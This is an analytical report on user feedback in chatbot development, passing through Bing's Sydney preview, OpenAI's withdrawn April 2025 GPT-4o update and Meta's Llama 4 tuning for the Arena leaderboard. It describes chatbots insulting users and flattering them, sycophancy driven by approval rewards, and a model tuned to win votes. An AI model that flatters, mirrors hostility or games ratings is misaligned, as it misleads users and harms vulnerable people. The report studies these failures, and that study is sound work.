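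OpenAI's 2021 division of labour, in which users supplied prompts and a recruited panel judged the answers, still looks sensible, though it needs some changes. Real users are the best source of prompts, and a panel can judge answers more evenly than the few users who press a feedback button. Several panel members need to judge each prompt, choosing between answers that differ in substance, and the company has to record each person's choices instead of only the winner. It will then know how many people its preferred version disappoints and who they are. More raters cannot settle what to do for those people, so the company will have to decide whether to offer them a second version, an adjustable setting or nothing at all.

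## Bing Chat's limited preview, 2023

Microsoft let the people who used its Bing chatbot judge the answers themselves, whereas OpenAI paid contractors to judge the answers to its API customers' prompts. Microsoft changed the product within days of hearing from its users. Outsiders can follow this preview closely because Microsoft described most of its changes in blog posts and gave access to reporters, including one from GeekWire.

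### The complaints about Sydney

Microsoft had experimented with chatbots in Bing since 2017. In late 2020 it began testing one, code-named Sydney, with some Bing users in India, and in 2021 it extended the test to a few countries. In the summer of 2022 OpenAI gave Microsoft a much more powerful model. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, citing people familiar with the project, that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022.

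On 23 November 2022, a user in India called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) takes its title from the chatbot's reply when Gupta threatened to report it, which also said that nobody would listen. The same thread contains a reply about feedback, which Willison (2023) quotes at length in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

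Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus points to a further complaint from 5 December.

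Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble what testers saw the following February, and Gupta posted them eleven weeks before any famous transcripts existed to imitate.

### The first ten days

Microsoft opened the preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Two weeks later, more than a million people had come off the waitlist. At first they could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, chatted with it for two hours. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023).

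At about the same time, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, its report on the first week. By then Microsoft had testers in over 169 countries. They liked the citations in Bing's answers but found it weak on very recent facts, such as live sports scores. They also reported slow loading and broken links, and asked for new features such as booking flights. In chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment".

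The last two findings are probably related. People chatting for entertainment are likely to have the longest chats, because they have no reason to stop once a question is answered, as someone looking up a train time does. Microsoft had designed the product for search, and the testers who had the most trouble with it were often using it for something else.

On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot lost all record of the old one.

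### What 71% approval can mean

According to the first-week report, 71% of testers gave the new Bing's answers a thumbs-up. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* repeated the figure and said it was for the search and answers features. In *Microsoft plans changes based on feedback for Bing Chat*, Kniskern (2023) instead took it as a rating from the chat's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

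Taken literally, Microsoft's wording means that 71% of testers pressed thumbs-up at least once, which would leave open how often the same people pressed thumbs-down. It would also be a remarkably high response rate for a feedback button. More likely, 71% of the clicks were positive. In that case the figure depends on response propensity, and the formula from the first section can be turned round to estimate how many users were satisfied. If F is the positive share of clicks, and satisfied users press a button r times as often as dissatisfied ones, the satisfied share is

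s = F/(F + r(1 − F))

With F at 0.71, the result varies a great deal with r:

- If satisfied users press twice as often, s is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.58), or about 55%.
- If both groups press equally often, s is 71%.
- If satisfied users press half as often, s is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.145), or about 83%.
- If they press a tenth as often, s is about 96%.

The 71% could overstate or understate testers' satisfaction. People who had queued for the new Bing may have clicked thumbs-up out of enthusiasm, which would raise r, but annoyed people are usually more inclined to complain, which would lower it. Without a measurement of r, the 71% could mean that the product satisfied barely half its testers or nearly all of them.

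Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would have revealed little about the hostile replies, because it covered search answers and the hostility appeared in chat. Rare faults also barely affect an average. If one reply in a thousand was hostile and every recipient was unhappy with it, removing all of those replies would raise the satisfied share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Microsoft learned about the hostility from what testers wrote and published, and from looking at long sessions separately.

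### Two causes and the remedies for each

Microsoft said it believed the bad replies had two causes. The first was that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model receives the whole conversation so far as one long text. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that after many turns the model could lose track of who had said what and begin predicting the user's next message instead of answering the last one. If the user had been writing insults, the most likely next message was another insult.

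The other explanation was that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. According to Parakhin, the two causes could reinforce each other, because a model that confuses the speakers may continue the user's side of an argument as if it were its own. In a chat of one or two turns, the model has little tone to mirror and few messages to attribute to the wrong speaker.

The five-turn limit addressed the first cause, because a chatbot that starts afresh after five turns can't lose track of the conversation in the fifteenth. It also helped somewhat with mirroring, because a quarrel had less time to develop. But it only restricted how people used the model. Parakhin conceded that it was the fastest remedy, not the best one. To allow longer chats, he wrote, Bing would have to run a model an extra time to detect changes of topic. That would use computing capacity and lengthen the wait for people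 who did not yet have access.

The daily limit addressed neither cause, since ten conversations of five turns each are no more confusing to the model than one. Around 17 February, Microsoft also added filters that, according to Willison, cut conversations off aggressively. When people asked about the chatbot's feelings or about Sydney, it replied that it preferred not to continue. The filters blocked some bad replies but didn't fix what caused them.

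Microsoft had promised users more control in response to mirroring, and in early March it added three settings. Precise gave shorter answers focused on search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between. Parakhin had written that his engineers could make Bing either interesting or strictly factual but found it very hard to make it both, so they let users choose. He said the settings differed in both their prompts and the training of their underlying models, so this was a change to the model as well as the product. Microsoft introduced the settings through an A/B test. On 1 March, about 90% of users had them and the other 10% were still a control group.

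The settings were better suited to helping testers who wanted exact figures than to curbing the chatbot's hostility. Microsoft had first suggested a choice between precision and creativity in the part of its report about search answers. Picking Creative does not ask the chatbot to be polite, so the setting alone would not stop it from mirroring a user's insults. Microsoft addressed the hostility more directly in the same release notes, announcing that it had improved behaviours that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial" or constrained them unnecessarily. It did not say whether it had retrained the model or rewritten its instructions.

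For factual questions, such as those about financial reports, Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much material from Bing's search results. This would change the model's input without further training.

### Testers ask for their long chats back

The limits immediately drew the opposite complaint. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media, and Warren found that the chatbot had become very basic and refused many requests. Parakhin asked his Twitter followers what the limits should be. Of the 64 who answered, 94% wanted more than six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and nobody voted to keep the existing limits. People who follow a Bing executive on Twitter are not typical users, but they were the ones who had noticed the change.

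Microsoft had justified the limit with usage data. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it wrote that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure makes the limit look less restrictive than it was. Five turns are ten messages, so the 1% covers only conversations at least five times as long as the new maximum. The limit must have interrupted more people than that figure suggests, but Microsoft did not publish the number. Finding an answer quickly is also a poor standard for people who were chatting for fun.

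Four days later, Microsoft gave some ground. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back and promised to work on it. It attributed the original limits to "a handful of cases". It raised them slightly at once and announced that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily total. Further increases followed quickly:

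| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* mentions that the limit per conversation briefly dropped from eight turns back to six by mistake.

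By the end of March, testers could again hold conversations of more than 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble. If these longer conversations were civil, the reason must have been changes to the models, their instructions and the filters, or users growing tired of provoking the chatbot, since the limit no longer prevented them. In a post reproduced by Digital Trends, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, announced the increase of 8 March and cited "steady progress with quality of experience". He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one remedy contributed. In May, three months after the launch, Microsoft dropped the waitlist and moved to an open preview.

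### Why the November complaints did not prevent the February failures

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. The Bing team also wrote that it would not typically find such long and intricate chats in internal testing. Jordi Ribas, who led the company's work on search, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from two weeks of real use than from several months in the lab.

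This is partly true, but the number of conversations alone doesn't explain it. If 1% of conversations reach 50 messages, 300 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Microsoft surely held more than 300 test conversations, so employees must have chatted differently from the public, probably asking a search question and stopping once they had the answer. Microsoft had also already tested the chatbot outside the laboratory, on members of the public including Gupta, and at least two of them had described the problem in writing.

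These complaints reached a forum where the person answering did not recognise them. Parakhin first claimed there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" in a year of tests, and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reports that Microsoft spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Both accounts can be true if the people doing the adjusting did not tell Parakhin why. Microsoft needed a better way of collecting complaints if nobody relevant had read them, or a better test of whether its fix had worked if engineers had read them and tried to fix the problem.

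The forum posts show that Microsoft had received the complaints, but not that anyone who decided on the launch had seen them. They therefore don't establish Marcus's suggestion that the company knew how badly the chatbot could behave and released it anyway.

The quiet year of tests that Parakhin described is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model changed during that time. He said that Sydney first ran on an older model and, by February 2023, on the best one OpenAI had produced. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

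Gupta was therefore probably talking to an early version of GPT-4, though this has not been established. If so, most of the year without complaints concerned a weaker model with less personality, and the lack of complaints about that model does not show how serious its successor's faults could be. Testing of the successor had lasted a few months at most and had produced complaints.

The Indian test had bypassed a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly, according to the New Yorker. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that the test lacked the board's approval. A review might have required someone to collect what users in India had written, but this is speculation.

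Haste is another possible reason. Warren's sources told him that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Google's chatbot, Bard. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing the model into Bing without more training. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that the company had not launched at once because it first had to build a "safety harness", according to HKCERT, a computer-security centre in Hong Kong. None of this shows that two more weeks would have been enough to fix the fault. If The Star is right, Microsoft had already spent longer than that on it.

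A careful reader of the forum in November could have learned that the chatbot sometimes became hostile to users, but not how often or why. The connection with long chats became clear only when many more people were using the chatbot. But two angry threads would have justified an inexpensive precaution, such as limiting conversation length at the start of the preview and relaxing the limit as the logs came in, or paying a few people to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft seems mostly to have overlooked its warnings, whereas OpenAI knew of testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update in April 2025 but gave more weight to good ratings.

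## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing a new version on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The new version praised almost anything. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* reproduces a reply telling one user that selling excrement on a stick was a genius idea. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

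OpenAI published a short statement within days and a longer account on 2 May. Six months later, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts differ in places, but they agree that users had liked the update in testing.

### From candidate changes to launch

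OpenAI usually tests many small changes to post-training separately and then combines the promising ones. The April candidates included changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory (its record of a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI blames the combination of changes, not that signal alone, for weakening the primary reward signal that had restrained sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

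OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before the April update. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore strengthened an existing tendency towards answers that people like.

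Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they chose, and how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day.

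The tests that OpenAI ran without users also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than with a model that agrees too readily with sincere ones.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model in tests it called "vibe checks". Accounts differ on how clearly these staff warned of a problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, although some testers were concerned about the tone and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Perhaps that discussion never reached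 the formal review. OpenAI knew that its experts had doubts, but it launched the model because users liked it.

OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, was a new system prompt that replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison at first thought the old wording had caused the problem, but OpenAI later confirmed that it had not. That fits OpenAI's account of the reward signals, which had changed the model itself.

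On Monday OpenAI began restoring GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates, including GG, were "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases occurred throughout the spring and summer, so HH, which was in service for only a few days, can hardly account for most of them. We also can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

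### How a little more weight on approval changes the winner

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose training scores an answer with two signals, a primary one, Q, which takes account of accuracy and honesty, and an approval signal, A, which predicts thumbs-up clicks:

score = (1 − w)Q + wA

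The weight w is the share of the score that depends on approval. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer gets 0.8 for Q and 0.5 for A, and a flattering one gets 0.6 for Q and 0.9 for A. The candid answer leads by 0.2 on Q and the flattering answer leads by 0.4 on A, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third.

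Suppose the company considers two changes. The first raises w from 0.25 to 0.30. The second gives the model a memory of the user's hopes, which makes its flattery more personal and raises that answer's A from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Version | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| More weight on approval | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Memory | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| Both changes | 0.710 | 0.720 |

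With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, so a team that tests the changes separately sees nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer scores higher by a hundredth of a point. Even that small lead matters, because reinforcement learning acts on it over many prompts and rounds. To catch this, the company would have to test the combined model with a measure that distinguishes flattery from a good answer.

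### Approval as a training target and as a launch test

OpenAI made two separate errors with users' approval, and correcting one would not have corrected the other.

The first error was to give approval too much influence in training. OpenAI's short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concentrates on this error and attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The remedy is to change the signals or their weights, for instance by giving a thumbs-up on personal advice less weight than one on working code.

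The second error was to base the launch decision on user approval. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in an A/B test that counts them, so the test was not an independent check on the training. HH may have won its A/B test partly because of the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw it.

Using approval to decide which model to launch would have been risky even if OpenAI had never trained on it. Suppose five candidates differ only by chance, and the company releases the one that users like most. If approval follows a bell curve, the winner's approval will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between approval and flattery is 0.5, the winner will also average 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate, though nobody trained any of them to flatter. If the company repeats this with every update and builds each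 on the last winner, the flattery can accumulate.

A company can train a model on approval fairly safely if it uses something else to decide whether to launch. OpenAI could have relied on its expert testers, whose judgement did not depend on clicks, but it overruled them.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

An approval signal favours flattery only if people tend to approve of it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that they do. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and using reward models in training sometimes made answers less truthful.

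That research mostly concerned checkable claims. People who ask whether they treated a friend badly can't look up the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

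The researchers first compared 11 language models with people. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that researchers had set up to support or criticise them. Participants who had the supportive conversation were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism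 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

Participants also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the same adviser. HH won on very similar measures. Many participants described the supportive models as "objective" or "fair", so they were unlikely to report the flattery as a fault.

The preference for the supportive model was modest, at 0.46 points on the seven-point quality scale in the live conversations. The reported margin of error suggests that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a randomly chosen rating of the supportive model would be higher than one of the critical model roughly 59% of the time. If people chose between two answers at that rate, a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula would score the supportive answer about 0.36 higher, enough for training to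 favour such answers.

The experiments have limits. All participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval rather than with neutral replies, because readers tended to take neutral replies as support, so some of the measured preference may be a dislike of being scolded. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident, but in the imagined disputes other people had already judged the participant's side to be in the wrong.

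Sycophancy also has sources other than thumbs-up clicks. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did, including those from the supervised fine-tuning stage, before any training on preferences. A company that removed every approval signal would still need to test for sycophancy.

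### What a short test of liking leaves out

OpenAI measured whether its A/B testers liked the model and came back to it. Both measures rise whether the model is helping someone or encouraging a bad idea. If OpenAI had asked the testers the questions that Cheng and colleagues asked, it might have found a problem after one conversation.

Other harms take longer to appear, and adding testers cannot make up for ending a test too early. If a harm starts only after a month of daily use, a one-week test would find no cases even among ten million users. The rule that n clean sessions limit a fault's rate to about 3/n would apply only to the first week. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people's crises lasted weeks or months, and many involved hours of conversation a day.

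Until late 2024, OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It then surveyed more than 4,000 users and worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI warned that this was a correlation, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, given this finding, the fact that users came back daily, which counted in HH's favour, was at best an ambiguous sign. To learn whether use causes harm, a company has to randomly assign users to two versions for months and ask them about their lives, including those who stop using the product.

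Averages over all conversations can also hide sycophancy, because it is concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a test that mixes such conversations with requests about recipes and spreadsheets, even a large increase in sycophancy on these subjects would barely change the overall rate.

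The flattery itself was easier to find. OpenAI's expert testers noticed it by reading the replies, and ChatGPT's users later noticed it the same way within a weekend.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI announced several changes to its process in May 2025. Their later history is mixed:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. Outsiders can rarely check this, because a personality update that OpenAI decides not to release usually leaves no public trace.
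- It would add sycophancy tests to its reviews before launch. GPT-5, which came out that August, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o, together with the organisation Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.
- It would sometimes run an opt-in alpha phase before launch. It is unclear whether it ever did, and its GPT-5.6 preview in 2026 was not open to volunteers.
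- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *Model release notes* now record changes to ChatGPT's models, including planned retirements.

OpenAI had also promised in April to let users choose among several default personalities, and they could do so by October.

OpenAI's incentives changed less than its procedures. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about how long they spent. But it also treated their returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A forum essay, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that companies tend to favor such figures over helpfulness, which is harder to measure and less closely tied to earnings.

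Events that autumn lend the argument some support. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. His memo again referred to signals from users, according to the passage that ziyunli quotes. These events don't show that OpenAI repeated the April error, since a company can use such signals and still test for flattery.

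### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 6–7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them immediately protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI responded within 24 hours by restoring GPT-4o as an option, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use it.

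On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), the company wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI reported that, with these in place, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026).

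In response to the protest, OpenAI tried to give a new model the qualities that protesters liked, but many of them had wanted the original model.

### The case for the warmer model

Many of the protesters had reasons other than missing the flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27% an emotional attachment, with some overlap. People had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around it. One described it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

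Others found GPT-5 less creative or objected to its manner. OpenAI had advertised the model as more intelligent, and one user responded, "A lot of smart people are assholes." Speakers of other languages complained too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing a model that felt like a friend.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that some users' posts described GPT-4o as vital support for people with chronic illness, disabilities or neurodivergence. Such a person may have tried several models and found only one that suited them, which an average of all users' preferences barely reflects.

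Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Paying customers had chosen GPT-4o from a menu, and the company took the choice away overnight. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,400 posts by theme, and found slightly more about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company than about people's experiences with the model. OpenAI could have avoided part of this anger by giving notice. It gave 15 days' notice in January 2026, and in May it announced 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

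Critics reply that the attachment was a product of the training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over an attachment, not a rational judgement about lost abilities, and cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits name GPT-4o. These are serious objections to keeping that model, but they do not show that its warmth was harmful. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies in a warm, human style had no more effect on people's judgement than replies in a machine-like style. The effect depended on whether the reply endorsed what the person had done. A friendly model that can still disagree with its users should therefore be possible, and a company told that "GPT-5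 is cold" need not make the model more agreeable in response.

### A vocal group and the whole user base

The 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts therefore show what some people valued in GPT-4o and why they were upset, but not how common their view was.

OpenAI's 0.1% covers the whole user base, but it measures only how many people chose GPT-4o, which is narrower than demand for it. Free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, as APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Few people change a default, either. According to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025), only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, compared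 with 24% a few days after its launch. Willison concluded that very few people had used the menu of models. The 0.1% also dates from almost six months after the protest. By then, some users had accepted the new models and others may have left.

Even a tiny share of users can be a lot of people. Fortune (2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate is probably too low, since the New York Times reported that hundreds of millions of people used the default model each day in the spring of 2025.

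A vocal group can also be right about a fault that doesn't show up in the average. In April 2025 the A/B test favoured HH, but the users who complained about its flattery were correct. Their number didn't matter, because anyone could see the problem by reading the replies. The August dispute was about which manner people preferred, so it mattered more how many people held each view and how much each person stood to lose. OpenAI kept working on how ChatGPT responded to people in distress, even though it estimated after GPT-5's release that only 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

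## Test versions of Llama 4 on a public voting site, 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update on its own users and kept the results private. That spring, Meta tested versions of its Llama 4 models on a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. Companies use these votes to choose between unreleased versions and to advertise the winner. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena.

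### From anonymous votes to a score

A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. It reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It reports scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Excluding ties, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of battles, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

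Some of the names that visitors see after voting are code names. In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously. A model stayed in the battles until its score settled or the company withdrew it. The company then privately received the score and a sample of the votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, compared with about 400 public models. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) describes an anonymous image model that appeared in August 2025 and soon had more votes than any model before it. Google released it two weeks later.

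This kind of preview has advantages. The volunteers ask their own questions, as OpenAI's first API customers did, and they also judge the answers. They don't know whose model wrote each answer, so a company's reputation can't affect their ratings.

### The two versions of Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

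Voters on the site saw an experimental version that differed from the one people could download. Meta's documentation described it in small print as "optimized for conversationality" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*). Users of the released model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that voters had seen. The site then published more than 2,000 of the battles. The experimental version's answers in these were consistently longer and more heavily formatted (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

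In a statement that Willison also quotes, the site's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to tighten their rules. Meta answered that it experiments with many variants and was curious to see what developers would build with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. However, Meta had not added that the score didn't apply to the open model.

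The released version came 32nd when the site tested it, according to a user's post of 11 April included in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AINews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models that ranked above it.

The two placings show that tuning can move a model about thirty places. The released model wasn't necessarily worse at useful work, since Meta had tuned the other one for chat and the site measures which chat replies people like. Voters had tested a model that most people never got to use, so their votes were weak evidence about the one Meta released.

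### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested far more than one version. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They used records covering 2 million battles and 243 models. To identify the anonymous models, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it.

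"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had ten and the small company Reka had one. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so individual attributions may be wrong. The three months studied also coincided with Meta's launch, and another company might have had as many variants in a different quarter.

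Private variants also bring in data. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt visitors send it, while a company whose model is hosted by someone else could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. The two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that Arena gave in its reply when it objected that the critics had understated the open models' share. The two sides disagree about whether the split is fair. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

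To test how useful the site's data are for training, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the site. They compared each version with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from visitors, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
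|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
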